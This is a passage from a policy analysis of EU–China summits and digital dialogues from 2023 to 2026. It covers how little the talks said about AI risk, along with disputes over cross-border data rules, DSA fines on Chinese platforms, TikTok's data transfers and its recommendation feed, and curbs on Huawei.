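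In *President Xi Jinping Meets European Council President Charles Michel* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that Xi called for dialogue and cooperation on AI and other issues "concerning the future of humanity". The ministry attributed nearly the same words to the two EU presidents, with climate change and AI as the examples. This account scores 1 because the ministry named no danger from AI, and the phrase, though it might refer to catastrophe, resembles "shared future for mankind", a foreign-policy slogan Xi has used for years.

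The ministry's account of the session with Premier Li Qiang, *Li Qiang Co-chairs the 24th China-EU Summit* (2023), mentions AI only when it reports that Michel and von der Leyen said they were ready to deepen cooperation on it. Its long list of agreed points includes emissions trading, food security and the resumption of flights, but not AI. CGTN's *Key takeaways from 24th China-EU Summit* (2023) reports that Wang Lutong, the Chinese diplomat in charge of European affairs, told reporters the two sides would hold another digital dialogue "at an appropriate time". They had not held one by the next summit.

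The two sides' accounts nonetheless agree more than usual, because both report a shared wish to cooperate on AI. *EU-China Summit Ends with Protocol of Divergences*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), concluded that both had declared cooperation on AI regulation. That is a slight overstatement, since the Chinese ministry did not mention regulation. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one drafted by the United States and the other by China. EU states and China therefore accepted both texts within a few months, though they would probably have done so without the summit.

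### July 2025

The 25th summit took place in Beijing on 24 July 2025. In the digital paragraph of its press release, *25th EU-China summit* (2025), the European Council reported three complaints: European companies had too little access to China's digital market, Chinese rules on data security and on sending data abroad were unclear, and malicious cyber activity was coming from China. The equivalent paragraph in 2023 had covered AI and technical standards, but the 2025 paragraph mentioned neither.

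The release also lists results of work since December 2023, including closer cooperation on emissions trading, a roadmap on recycling and reuse, a dialogue on financial regulation, and a revived group on the chemicals used to make illegal drugs. None of the listed results concerns AI. The list is not exhaustive, but an EU–China project on AI would probably have been prominent enough to include.

The leaders' own remarks add nothing about AI. *Statement by President von der Leyen at the joint press conference* (2025) covers market access, overproduction in Chinese industry, rare earths, Ukraine and climate change. *Opening remarks by President von der Leyen with President Costa* (2025), delivered to Li Qiang, covers trade and climate.

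When António Costa, Michel's successor, met Xi, he listed six global challenges on which the EU wished to work with China (*Opening remarks by President António Costa at the meeting*, 2025). They were the same six that the national leaders had named in June 2023, in the same order. His staff had evidently taken the list from the earlier text, so the absence of AI is weak evidence of how he viewed Xi's offer. An EU leader could have raised part of extreme AI risk without going beyond the list, because pandemic preparedness plausibly includes preventing someone from using AI to design a pathogen.

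Xi said China was ready for "policy communication and practical cooperation" with the EU on AI, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Xi Jinping Meets with President of the European Council António Costa* (2025). He made the offer just after talking about climate, near the end of the last of his three proposals for the relationship, which was about multilateralism. In Chinese diplomacy, "practical cooperation" usually means projects such as joint research or investment. "Policy communication" could have led to an exchange about AI rules, and even about dangerous models, if the EU had taken it up.

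Li Qiang also mentioned AI, but as an area for economic cooperation. According to CGTN's *Chinese premier* (2025), he wanted the two sides to expand this cooperation in "emerging areas", and named AI, the digital economy and green development.

The Chinese accounts don't mention any response from the EU leaders to either remark. According to the ministry, they told Xi that they wanted to work together on climate change, and according to CGTN, they told Li that they wanted to work together on climate and biodiversity. In 2023 the ministry had described the EU presidents as interested in AI in both meetings. Chinese officials have a strong reason to publicise European agreement with a proposal by Xi, so if Costa or von der Leyen had welcomed the offer, the ministry would probably have reported it.

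Beijing didn't give the offer much publicity either. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on July 25, 2025*, from the day after the summit, sets out the "common understandings" reached there but doesn't mention AI. Xinhua's *China, EU leaders chart course for future cooperation amid global challenges* (2025), a long summary of Xi's three proposals, includes the sentence on climate but leaves out the one on AI.

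| Summit | Account | What it contains on AI | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | EU press release, copied by IEU Monitoring | Fair competition and human rights | 2 |
| December 2023 | Press conference, von der Leyen | Unnamed "big risks", binding rules, global cooperation | 2 |
| December 2023 | Press conference, Michel | Nothing | 0 |
| December 2023 | Xi's meeting, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | A subject for dialogue and cooperation | 1 |
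| December 2023 | Li's session, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | A field of cooperation | 1 |
| July 2025 | EU press release, European Council | Nothing | 0 |
| July 2025 | Press conference, von der Leyen | Nothing | 0 |
| July 2025 | Opening remarks, Costa | Nothing | 0 |
| July 2025 | Xi's meeting, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | An offer of policy talks and projects | 1 |
| July 2025 | Li's session, CGTN | An emerging area of economic cooperation | 1 |

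The 2023 summit therefore scores 2 and the 2025 summit 1. Xi's offer to talk about policy doesn't count as an exchange about rules, because nobody reported that one took place. The leaders said less about AI in 2025 than in 2023, although AI models had become far more capable.

### Why only the Chinese side mentioned AI

The EU's press release omits all three of Xi's proposals, including his offer, because it records only what the EU said and what both sides agreed. This doesn't explain why the EU's leaders apparently didn't raise AI themselves, although von der Leyen had done so in 2023.

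The short meeting probably had little to do with it. The Commission had proposed two days, but Foreign Minister Wang Yi made clear during a visit to Brussels that China preferred one, according to PISM's *EU-China Summit in Beijing* (2025). However, the 2023 summit also took a day, and the leaders still discussed AI, along with the Middle East, Korea and Afghanistan. There was also enough space in the 2025 press release to cover plastic pollution and protected names for regional foods.

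The EU's other priorities better explain the focus of the July 2025 summit. Its goods deficit with China had reached €305 billion in 2024. In spring 2025, China had nearly stopped exporting seven rare-earth elements and magnets that carmakers need, before moving to a slow licensing system. The EU had just sanctioned two Chinese banks over Russia's war in Ukraine, and Beijing was threatening to respond. *EU-China ties at 'inflection point', von der Leyen says* (Chen, Lee and Chen, Reuters, 2025) described a tense summit dominated by trade and Ukraine.

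But most of these disputes already existed in December 2023, when the EU complained about a trade deficit of almost €400 billion and asked China to restrain Russia. Von der Leyen still discussed AI with Xi that month. In July 2025, she could also have briefly explained to him the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. These were due to take effect nine days after the summit, including for Chinese developers that sell in Europe.

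Europeans may also have distrusted the offer. Guo said at his press conference that China hoped the EU would ease its restrictions on high-tech exports, and a European adviser could reasonably suspect that "practical cooperation" on AI was another way of asking for this. Before the summit, Grzegorz Stec, head of the Brussels office of MERICS, said that Beijing wanted to "erode" Europe's de-risking policy, according to *EU-China summit exposes deepening tensions* (2025) by Yuchen Li of the German broadcaster DW. But distrust is a better reason to refuse joint projects than to refuse to talk about danger, and there is no public sign that it determined the outcome.

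Trade talks with the United States may not fully explain why the July 2025 summit produced no joint text on AI. According to DW, EU diplomats said the day before the summit that they were close to a deal with Washington on a 15% tariff, half of what President Trump had threatened. A joint AI text with Beijing would have been badly timed. But the EU agreed to a climate text with China even though Trump was taking the United States out of the Paris climate agreement.

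The most convincing explanation is that nobody had prepared the subject for the July 2025 summit. Jourová had been to Beijing less than three months before the 2023 summit, and the Bletchley summit had since made AI risk topical. Before the 2025 summit, there had been no digital dialogue for almost two years. The economic dialogue due beforehand did not take place, although the climate and strategic dialogues both met that month. Von der Leyen and Costa therefore had no recent talks on AI to refer to and no draft to approve. They were unlikely to start on AI from nothing while a shortage of rare earths threatened to stop car factories.

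### Li Qiang's proposal in Shanghai

Beijing had its own AI plan to promote that week. On the day of the summit, the foreign ministry announced that Li Qiang would open the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier co-chairs 25th China-EU Summit with EU leaders* (2025).

In Shanghai, Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which the government was considering basing in the city. Reuters (2025) reported that he complained AI governance was fragmented and wanted countries to coordinate more closely on a framework they could all recognise. WIPO's *Global Solidarity in the AI Era* (2025) summarises his three suggestions as wider access to AI's benefits, more cooperation on innovation and stronger joint governance. According to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025), he said China was willing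 to offer "more Chinese solutions".

TechNode (2025), a news site on Chinese technology, reported that the organisation was meant to respond to the needs of developing countries and narrow the gap in access to AI. The site also reported that Li said a balance between development and safety was urgently needed. At the same opening ceremony, Geoffrey Hinton, who would speak to EU leaders in Dublin more than a year later, called for international cooperation on AI safety.

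Two days after presenting AI to the EU's presidents as an area for business, Li seems to have raised "safety" with a conference audience in Shanghai, though the word is too vague to count as a mention of extreme risk. He may have treated the two events differently because premiers usually handle economic matters at these summits, whereas the Shanghai event was about governing AI.

Xi's offer was probably a restatement of an established position rather than an advertisement for the new organisation. He had made a similar offer in December 2023, when there was no Chinese AI conference to advertise, and the ministry's account of his 2025 meeting doesn't mention the organisation. However, the timing would fit an advertisement, and both Xi and Li placed cooperation on AI within multilateralism. The Shanghai plan might also have made Europeans more careful, though they didn't say so publicly, because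 a warm reply on Thursday could have looked by Saturday like support for a body that China would host.

China has continued to present international cooperation on AI mainly as a matter of development. At the same Shanghai conference a year later, several government departments issued a plan with measures in eight areas, including the supply of data, access to computing power and open-source software, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The outcome with the United States was different from that with the EU. In May 2026, ten months after Xi made his offer to the EU, China and the United States agreed during a visit by Trump to start a government dialogue on AI, CGTN (2026) reported.

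### The climate statement from the same summit

Although AI received no response, the leaders approved a joint text on climate change. According to a Bloomberg story summarised in Carbon Brief's *EU-China climate 'leadership'*, they promised to cooperate on the energy transition and methane, and to deliver new climate plans for 2035 before the UN climate conference in Brazil that November. The EU and China both submitted their plans shortly before the conference opened.

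Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 24 July 2025* (2025) noted that the EU called the text a "joint press statement" while China called it a "joint statement". It carried no leaders' names and gave few specifics, according to E&E News' *EU and China promise joint leadership on climate amid 'turbulent' geopolitics*. Still, both governments had approved it, and PISM considered it the summit's most important outcome for the EU.

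The two sides disagreed about climate policy. In 2023 von der Leyen said she was "very worried" about new coal power plants in China, and in 2025 the EU was still asking Beijing to join a global pledge on methane and to give more money to poorer countries. They still approved a text on climate, which left out trade, including the dispute over electric cars. They could have approved a similar text on dangerous AI models that left out computer chips and data flows.

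Climate had several advantages over AI, however:

- A treaty with deadlines already bound both sides. The Paris Agreement requires every party to submit a more ambitious climate plan every five years, and the third round was due in 2025, according to the IISD (2025), a research institute on sustainable development. Brussels and Beijing were partly promising to do what they already had to do. No AI treaty covers both. The EU signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024, but China has not joined it.

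- Officials had worked together for years. The EU launched its emissions trading system, in which companies buy and sell permits to pollute, in 2005. China later built its own, and von der Leyen said in 2023 that the two sides shared advice on which mistakes to avoid. On AI, ministers had held two digital dialogues in five years, each with several other subjects to cover.

- A UN conference was less than four months away, and governments had to bring plans to it. AI had international summits as well, including one in Paris in February 2025 where the EU and China signed the same declaration, but nobody had to arrive with a national plan.

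- Both sides could look good by comparison with the United States. Climate campaigners wanted the EU and China to fill the gap left by Trump, according to Energy Connects' *EU and China Pledge Climate Leadership Role as US Retreats*. On AI, Europe depended on American models and had few of its own, so it had more to lose by siding with Beijing.

David Waskow of the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, concluded in *STATEMENT* (2025) that climate cooperation "can still rise above geopolitical tensions". He was right about the July 2025 summit, but a trade dispute stopped EU and Chinese leaders from adopting a climate text at their 2017 summit. An AI text would probably be just as vulnerable, even if it had a treaty and years of joint work behind it.

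The emissions trading work would be the easiest part to copy, because the two sides can compare problems in their carbon markets without giving away valuable technology. Staff at the EU's AI Office and Chinese regulators could similarly discuss how they check developers' safety tests, where companies evade the rules, and how they respond to incidents. They wouldn't need a treaty to begin, but ministers would have to instruct them, and the digital dialogue is the obvious place to do that.

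The leaders also had easier options in July 2025. They could have repeated in a joint text the Bletchley Declaration's statement that AI could cause catastrophic harm, which both sides had already accepted. That would have reached level 4. They could also have endorsed the proposed UN scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created a month later. There is no sign that anyone at the Beijing summit suggested either.

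## What the digital talks are mostly about: data flows, platforms and market access

Most of the digital talks between Brussels and Beijing are about three commercial disputes: what data companies may send across borders, how Chinese shopping and video platforms behave in Europe, and which technology firms each side lets into its market. These disputes are probably part of the reason extreme AI risk is nearly absent from the talks, but the evidence for this is weaker than one would expect from the crowded agenda.

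### Chinese data rules and a carmaker's brakes

European data law starts from the rights of individuals. Chinese law starts from the interests of the state and sorts data by how sensitive it is for national security, according to Kommerskollegium's *Economic Security and Digital Trade* (2026), a report from Sweden's National Board of Trade. China has three main laws on the subject:

- Under the Cybersecurity Law (2017), operators of critical infrastructure must keep personal information and "important data" inside China. They need a security assessment and official approval to send any of it abroad.
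- The Data Security Law (2021) covers nearly all other data too, and grades it by its relevance to national security, the economy and the public interest.
- Under the Personal Information Protection Law (2021), a company that exports personal data needs each person's separate consent. It also needs a security review, a certificate or a standard contract with the foreign recipient.

"Important data" causes the most trouble. Since 2022, companies have needed security approval to export any of it from China, but the laws define the term so vaguely that foreign firms often keep all their data there to be safe.

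Suppose a German manufacturer makes car brakes in Changchun, and on wet mornings the brakes in some of its test cars respond a fraction of a second late. The engineers who designed the brakes, in Stuttgart, ask for the brake-pressure logs, the cars' positions, video from the outside cameras and the drivers' names.

The company's lawyers first have to sort this data. The pressure logs are probably harmless. The video is a problem because Chinese rules for car data, in force since October 2021, treat outside footage that shows faces or number plates as "important data". The positions may count as well if a car passed a military site. To export either, the company has to apply to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and explain what it wants to send, to whom and why. The CAC has 45 working days to decide after it accepts the application, and can extend that period.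 The company also needs the drivers' consent.

The company could send only the pressure logs, but then the engineers in Stuttgart couldn't tell which roads were wet. It could wait for approval and leave the fault unrepaired in the meantime, or it could hire a second team of engineers in China, which is roughly what many firms do. Kommerskollegium found that companies often have to keep data and staff in each place and run separate computer systems that work poorly together.

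Beijing's worry has some basis, because a fleet of cars with cameras can map a country. The European Commission has been assessing the security of connected cars in Europe for similar reasons.

China has also relaxed some of its rules. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the authorities clarified that a company does not hold "important data" unless they have told the company that it does. This helps firms in sectors with no official definition of important data, but probably does little for the car industry, which has one. Since 2024, free-trade zones have been able to publish "negative lists" of the data in an industry that still needs official clearance to leave China. The industry's other data can leave with fewer formalities. Only a few zones have published lists, and some of the lists cover a single industry.

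### The data-flow mechanism of 2024

Věra Jourová and Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing met in September 2023 but did not solve the problem of industrial data. TechNode reported that the Commission described the difficulties European companies had in using their data, and that Zhang replied by stressing China's openness to foreign companies. Their meeting and the economic dialogue a week later led to a new channel, the Cross-Border Data Flow Communication Mechanism. Wang Jingtao, deputy director of the CAC, and Sabine Weyand, head of the Commission's trade department, chaired its first meeting, held by video on 27 August 2024.

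The mechanism covers only non-personal data, such as readings from machines. Personal data would be much harder to negotiate over, because its protection is a fundamental right in the EU. Kommerskollegium considers it unrealistic that China could obtain an "adequacy decision", the Commission's finding that a country protects personal data well enough for companies to send it there freely.

Even on machine data, the two sides wanted different things. The CAC spoke of exchanging policies and practices, while the Commission wanted practical solutions for European companies, especially in finance, pharmaceuticals, cars and information technology. Ursula von der Leyen told the Chinese magazine Caixin that China's willingness to set up the mechanism was "a big step forward", but that specific progress had to follow.

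Kommerskollegium concluded in 2026 that the mechanism had not yet brought companies any measurable improvement. It thinks the two legal systems are unlikely to converge. It advises the EU to limit the damage, for example by exploring encryption for European firms in China and signing more digital trade agreements with trusted partners. It also reports that the technical dialogue on information and communication technology, which the two sides agreed in 2023 to resume, has not been held since 2020.

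### Europe's own limits: TikTok and DeepSeek

European authorities also restrict data transfers to China. In a decision dated 30 April 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined the video platform TikTok €530 million. The Irish regulator leads on TikTok because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin. TikTok stored Europeans' data outside China, but its staff in China could access it remotely, which the regulator counted as a transfer. The fear is that the Chinese state could obtain the data, because a 2017 law obliges Chinese companies and citizens to assist the intelligence services. Kommerskollegium notes that the services don't need a court order.

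TikTok appealed, arguing that a company only had to satisfy itself that the data was safe. The Irish High Court rejected this argument on 3 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *Verify, Guarantee, Demonstrate*. The judgment requires a company to show that it assessed the risk properly. If the regulator finds a gap in the assessment, it can rule against the company without examining Chinese law.

The court still told the regulator to reconsider its order to suspend the transfers, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026). Reports differ on whether the court upheld the fine. Stanciuc (2026), in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*, wrote that it had, while The Irish Times reported on the same day that the judgment on the fine was not yet out. More than a year after the original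 decision, it was still unsettled whether TikTok's staff in China may access Europeans' data.

The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek faced similar objections. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data after the company claimed that European law did not apply to it. That June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content, saying the company had not shown that German users' data was safe in China.

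Both authorities acted against a Chinese AI developer to protect privacy, not to prevent dangerous uses of AI. A chatbot that stored every conversation on a server in Frankfurt could satisfy both authorities and still help a user make a nerve agent.

### Fines for Temu and AliExpress, findings against TikTok

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. It requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create for society. The Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

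By late July 2026 the Commission had issued three fines under the DSA. Two went to Chinese marketplaces and totalled €750 million. The third and smallest, €120 million, went to the American platform X.

| Company | Main steps under the DSA | Fines |
|---|---|---|
| AliExpress | Fine on 20 July 2026; deadline for an action plan on 20 October | €550 million |
| Temu | Fine on 28 May 2026; Commission's acceptance of an action plan on 26 October; new preliminary findings on 17 November | €200 million |
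| TikTok | Preliminary findings on researchers' access to data (October 2025), addictive design (February 2026), protection of minors (July) and its video feed (November); binding commitments on advertising (December 2025) | None |
| Shein | Open proceedings as of July 2026 | None |

The marketplace cases are about ordinary products. Jahangir (2026) reported in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* that testers posing as customers bought goods on Temu. A very high share of the phone chargers they selected failed basic electrical safety tests, and many baby toys had detachable parts that could choke a child or contained too much of a harmful chemical. The Commission fined Temu for underestimating such risks. Temu called the fine disproportionate and said the decision concerned its 2024 assessment, not its current systems.

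Temu then promised five measures, including better ways to measure whether its precautions work. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reported that Temu had four months to produce an interim assessment. Three weeks later, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* set out new findings of weak product checks, weak moderation and ineffective penalties for sellers. These findings are provisional, and Temu can contest them.

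AliExpress received the largest fine so far. According to Pala (2026), in *EU fines AliExpress $628M for failing to curb illegal products*, it had overestimated how well its systems found illegal goods and employed too few people to review listings. Sellers could avoid checks by putting products in the wrong category. ČT24 reported in *Evropská komise vyměřila AliExpressu za nelegální výrobky pokutu 550 milionů eur* that illegal goods often stayed on sale for weeks after AliExpress had detected them.

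These companies are too large for officials to ignore. AliExpress had about 193 million EU users at the end of 2025, Shein 156 million and Temu 130 million. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said one in five Europeans shopped on at least one of them every month (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*). In July 2026 the EU began charging a €3 customs duty on cheap parcels from China.

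Ministers have little to negotiate in a DSA case, though. The Commission investigates, the company defends itself, and EU courts can review the Commission's decision. A vice-premier may complain that Brussels singles out Chinese firms, but a commissioner can't lawfully offer to cancel a fine in return for easier data exports. Ministers can do more about the unsafe goods themselves, for example through the 2023 product-safety plan.

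### Who may sell what: cloud services and Huawei

European digital companies complain that they cannot compete freely in China. Cloud providers, for example, must keep their data centres in China and leave control with Chinese entities, so a European firm can't simply extend its own service there. In the talks on the frozen investment agreement, the EU sought market access for European cloud services but did not address data transfers.

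Beijing's main complaint in 2026 was about the Commission's proposal to revise the EU's Cybersecurity Act. The revision would let the Commission identify "countries of cybersecurity concern" and "high-risk suppliers", partly on non-technical grounds such as a foreign government's influence over a company. The EU could then exclude those suppliers from sensitive equipment in 18 critical sectors, including energy, transport and telecommunications.

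The obvious targets are Huawei and ZTE, Chinese makers of network equipment. The Commission already calls both high-risk and has asked member states to remove them from their networks, but national governments decide whether to do so. The revision would make the Commission's recommendations binding, according to Antena 3's *Germania și Spania se opun planului UE de a elimina Huawei*. RTP's *Pequim cancela diálogos com UE face a crescentes tensões comerciais* adds that Huawei could also be removed from systems connected to solar power.

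The security argument is that a supplier could build in a hidden way to spy on a network or disable it. Huawei and ZTE deny doing this, and Huawei objects to excluding companies because of their home country. The Commission estimates that replacing Chinese equipment would cost phone operators between €3.4 billion and €4.3 billion over three years. In May 2026, Germany and Spain opposed a binding EU ban because they wanted to keep the decision national, feared Chinese retaliation, and thought a ban could raise the cost of Europe's planned AI infrastructure. Because of its own security concerns, Germany has still ordered Huawei and ZTE parts to be removed from the core of its 5G networks by the end of 2026.

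China has opposed the proposal through several channels. Its commerce ministry sent formal comments to the Commission on 17 April and threatened countermeasures if the EU passed the law unchanged, according to 24 Chasa's *КМГ* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper item credited to the state-run China Media Group. Știrile ProTV's *China amenință UE cu contramăsuri comerciale* reports that Chinese embassies took the same message to national governments. In June China asked the EU at the World Trade Organization to delete or substantially amend the disputed provisions, according to Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese businesses warn EU's proposed cybersecurity and industrial bills violate WTO rules* (2026) reports that China's trade promotion agency was still asking for changes at the end of July.

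China has not campaigned on this scale over any European proposal about extreme AI risk. In this case, Chinese officials had a named company, an estimated cost and a draft law to argue about.

### Do these disputes push AI risk aside?

Trade disputes can displace AI risk only if someone wants to discuss it and the disputes get in the way. Whether this happens is difficult to test, because the published record contains only one clear attempt to raise AI risk, Jourová's trip to Beijing in 2023. Disputes could displace it because meeting time is limited, because the officials involved have commercial responsibilities, or because participants prefer subjects that bring measurable gains.

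The EU and China held only two digital dialogues between 2020 and late 2026, so ministers have had very little time to spend on any one subject. The best evidence of this is Jourová's short visit to Beijing, when AI was one of five main subjects.

However, Kommerskollegium found that the digital dialogue mostly stayed with general themes and did not tackle concrete problems of data governance. This suggests that data flows did not use up the time that AI risk needed. Ministers passed the detailed work on data flows to other officials, which should have freed some time for AI at a later dialogue.

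Governments can also schedule more meetings when they care enough. When the trade consultations opened in June 2026, the two sides immediately planned another ministerial meeting for October, The Straits Times reported. Limited time therefore explains why Jourová could not say much about AI risk in one afternoon, but not why nobody scheduled more time.

Officials with commercial jobs, who have good reason to discuss AI as a business, take part in the talks. The data mechanism is the clearest example. The Commission's trade department led it for the EU. On the Chinese side, the commerce and industry ministries attended, along with the foreign ministry, the data bureau and the CAC. In Lisbon in 2025, the Chinese official who spoke at an event promoting cooperation on AI was the deputy head of the commerce ministry's service trade department, according to Caixin Global.

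But organisations that regulate AI also took part in the first data meeting. DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital department, includes the EU's AI Office, and the CAC, which co-chaired, is China's main regulator of chatbots. Both could have sent an AI specialist if their political leaders had asked for one. Jourová was the commissioner for values and transparency, and she planned to raise extreme risk although her agenda was full of commercial matters. Commercial portfolios therefore explain the content of the working-level talks better than they explain that of the ministers' talks.

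One explanation for this focus is that officials have to show measurable results at home. A commissioner can tell exporters that approvals now take six weeks instead of six months, or tell parents that Chinese customs officers have stopped a shipment of dangerous toys, but she can't count the engineered pathogens that an agreement on AI risk prevented. The 2023 dialogue fits this explanation, since its clearest result was a plan on product safety, and so does von der Leyen's request for specific progress on data.

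The data mechanism is hard to explain by its results, because it has brought no measurable gain since the two sides set it up. Perhaps the hope of a gain was enough to motivate them, and European companies also kept asking for action. Temu drew similar complaints from the consumer organisation BEUC and 17 of its national members before the Commission investigated, according to Khaleej Times' *Temu fined $232 million for breaching EU rules* (2026). Brussels and Beijing have never compared their tests for biological misuse, but no company loses sales as a result, so few people raise it with a commissioner.

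This third explanation is the most convincing, though the evidence for it is indirect, since no published document shows an official choosing data flows over AI risk. If it is right, officials who want to discuss extreme risk could simply ask for something they can count, such as a first exchange of incident reports, which would give them a result to announce.

### Platform enforcement as AI governance

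Some enforcement against Chinese platforms is already AI governance. TikTok's "For You" feed is an AI system that predicts which video will keep a user watching. On 6 November 2026 the Commission provisionally found that the feed can draw people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm or body image. EU officials called this the first time they had directly challenged the engagement-based recommendation system of a major social media platform (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

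The Commission asked TikTok to change the system so that it gives more weight to what users say they want and stops using viewing time as a criterion, ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK* reported. If TikTok complies, a European regulator will have altered the objective of an AI system built by a Chinese company, which is more than any EU–China statement on AI has achieved. TikTok may well fight the finding. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the company called the February finding, on addictive design, "categorically false".

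The methods used in platform cases would also be useful for checking dangerous AI models. In the Temu case, the Commission had independent testers check the goods instead of relying on the company's own risk assessment. In the TikTok privacy case, the Irish court put the burden of proof on the company. A European regulator could likewise ask a Chinese AI developer to prove that it had tested a model for biological misuse, then have someone else repeat the test.

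The DSA and the AI Act both use the term "systemic risk", which makes them seem to overlap more than they do. Systemic risks under the DSA include illegal content, harm to minors and damage to elections, public security or public health. If a video platform spread instructions for making a pathogen, the DSA could apply to the platform but would do little about the developer whose model generated the instructions.

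| Danger | Main EU law that addresses it | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A feed shows a depressed teenager more and more videos about self-harm | DSA | Smaller platforms, which have lighter duties |
| Staff in China open Europeans' private data | Data protection law | Data about machines |
| A supplier uses its equipment to shut down a phone network | Proposed Cybersecurity Act revision | Attacks that don't need the supplier's help |
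| A model helps a terrorist make a biological weapon | AI Act | Developers that don't offer models in the EU |
| AI agents escape from a laboratory in China and attack European hospitals | AI Act in part, if the developer offers the model in the EU | Most of what happens inside the laboratory |

Even the AI Act's rules on systemic risk may not cover some Chinese models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. DeepSeek-V3, the base for the chatbot that alarmed European privacy regulators in early 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ by a standard estimate, roughly a third of the threshold. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but this does not happen automatically.

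Another limit is that platform enforcement is slow. The Commission opened its case against AliExpress in March 2024 and issued the fine 28 months later. A marketplace can still remove a dangerous charger after that long. But if DeepSeek or another Chinese developer released a dangerous open-weight model, people could copy it to thousands of computers on the first day, and a fine would not remove those copies.

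## Whether trade disputes decide if the digital dialogue takes place

Trade tensions are the most likely reason Beijing called off the digital dialogue planned for 23 June 2026. They explain the rest of the dialogue's history less well. Ministers held the second session in 2023, five days after the EU announced an investigation into Chinese electric cars. They held no sessions in 2021 or 2022, although several other dialogues went ahead in those years.

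| Date | Meeting | Outcome | Main dispute at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2020 | Digital dialogue, first session | Held by video | Slow talks on an investment agreement |
| 27–28 September 2021 | Climate and strategic dialogues | Held | Sanctions over Xinjiang |
| 1 April 2022 | 23rd summit | Held by video | Russia's invasion of Ukraine |
| 19 July 2022 | Economic and trade dialogue | Held by video | Russia's war, market access |
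| 18 September 2023 | Digital dialogue, second session | Held in Beijing | Electric-car investigation |
| 25 September 2023 | Economic and trade dialogue | Held in Beijing | Electric-car investigation |
| 7 December 2023 | 24th summit | Held in Beijing | Trade deficit, Russia's war |
| 27 August 2024 | Data-flow mechanism (senior officials) | Held by video | EU duties on electric cars |
| Before the July 2025 summit | Economic and trade dialogue | Refused by the EU | Rare earths, market access |
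| July 2025 | Strategic and climate dialogues, 25th summit | Held | Rare earths, Russia's war |
| 23 June 2026 | Digital dialogue, third session | Called off by Beijing | Planned EU curbs on Chinese goods and suppliers |
| 29 June 2026 | Trade and Investment Consultations, first meeting | Held in Brussels | Planned EU curbs, trade deficit |
| 8–9 October 2026 | Trade and Investment Consultations, second meeting | Held in Beijing | Hybrid cars, trade deficit |
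| 23 November 2026 | Economic and financial dialogue | Held in Beijing | Trade deficit |

The EU and China have had a serious dispute every year since 2020, so any missed meeting can easily be blamed on one. Looking at which meetings went ahead during the same dispute is more informative.

### No digital dialogue in 2021 or 2022

On 22 March 2021 the EU imposed sanctions on four Chinese officials and one organisation over abuses in Xinjiang. China responded the same day with sanctions on four organisations and ten Europeans, including members of the European Parliament. The dispute was about human rights, but it stopped the EU–China investment agreement from taking effect.

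Ministers kept meeting on other subjects despite the sanctions. Frans Timmermans, then the Commission's executive vice-president for climate, and Vice-Premier Han Zheng held the second climate dialogue that September. They agreed on a common text, the EEAS's *Joint Press Communiqué following the Second EU-China High Level Environment and Climate* (2021), which reaffirmed that the dialogue would remain a key platform. The two sides' foreign-policy chiefs spoke the next day.

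The pandemic doesn't fully explain the delay either. China kept its borders mostly closed until January 2023, which made visits difficult, but the first digital dialogue had been a video call. Vice-Premier Liu He, who led the Chinese side, co-chaired the economic dialogue by video in July 2022 and could have done the same for a second digital dialogue.

Another possible explanation is that neither side cared enough to arrange a session. Margrethe Vestager, who had chaired the first session for the EU, was also responsible for the new EU–US Trade and Technology Council, which first met in Pittsburgh on 29 September 2021. Her colleagues were busy negotiating the EU's new laws on platforms and AI. There is no public sign that anyone scheduled a digital session with China in those two years and then cancelled it.

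### The 2023 session as a counterexample

The digital dialogue of September 2023 went ahead despite a new trade dispute, which suggests that such disputes don't by themselves decide whether it takes place. Ursula von der Leyen announced the electric-car investigation on 13 September, and China's commerce ministry accused the EU of protectionism the next day. Zhang Guoqing still received Věra Jourová in Beijing for the dialogue on 18 September, and the economic dialogue followed a week later.

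Beijing had enough time in those five days to cancel the 2023 dialogue. It may have gone ahead because the investigation had only just begun and Chinese officials still hoped to influence it, although most of the EU measures that worried Beijing in June 2026 were also unfinished when it cancelled. Beijing may also have valued high-level visits more in 2023, when it was trying to win back foreign investors after the pandemic.

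A second counterexample is from August 2024, when senior officials held the first meeting of the data-flow mechanism less than two months after the EU began charging provisional duties on Chinese electric cars. European companies wanted easier data exports from China whatever happened to the car industry, and the dispute evidently didn't stop the officials from discussing them.

### The EU's refusal in 2025

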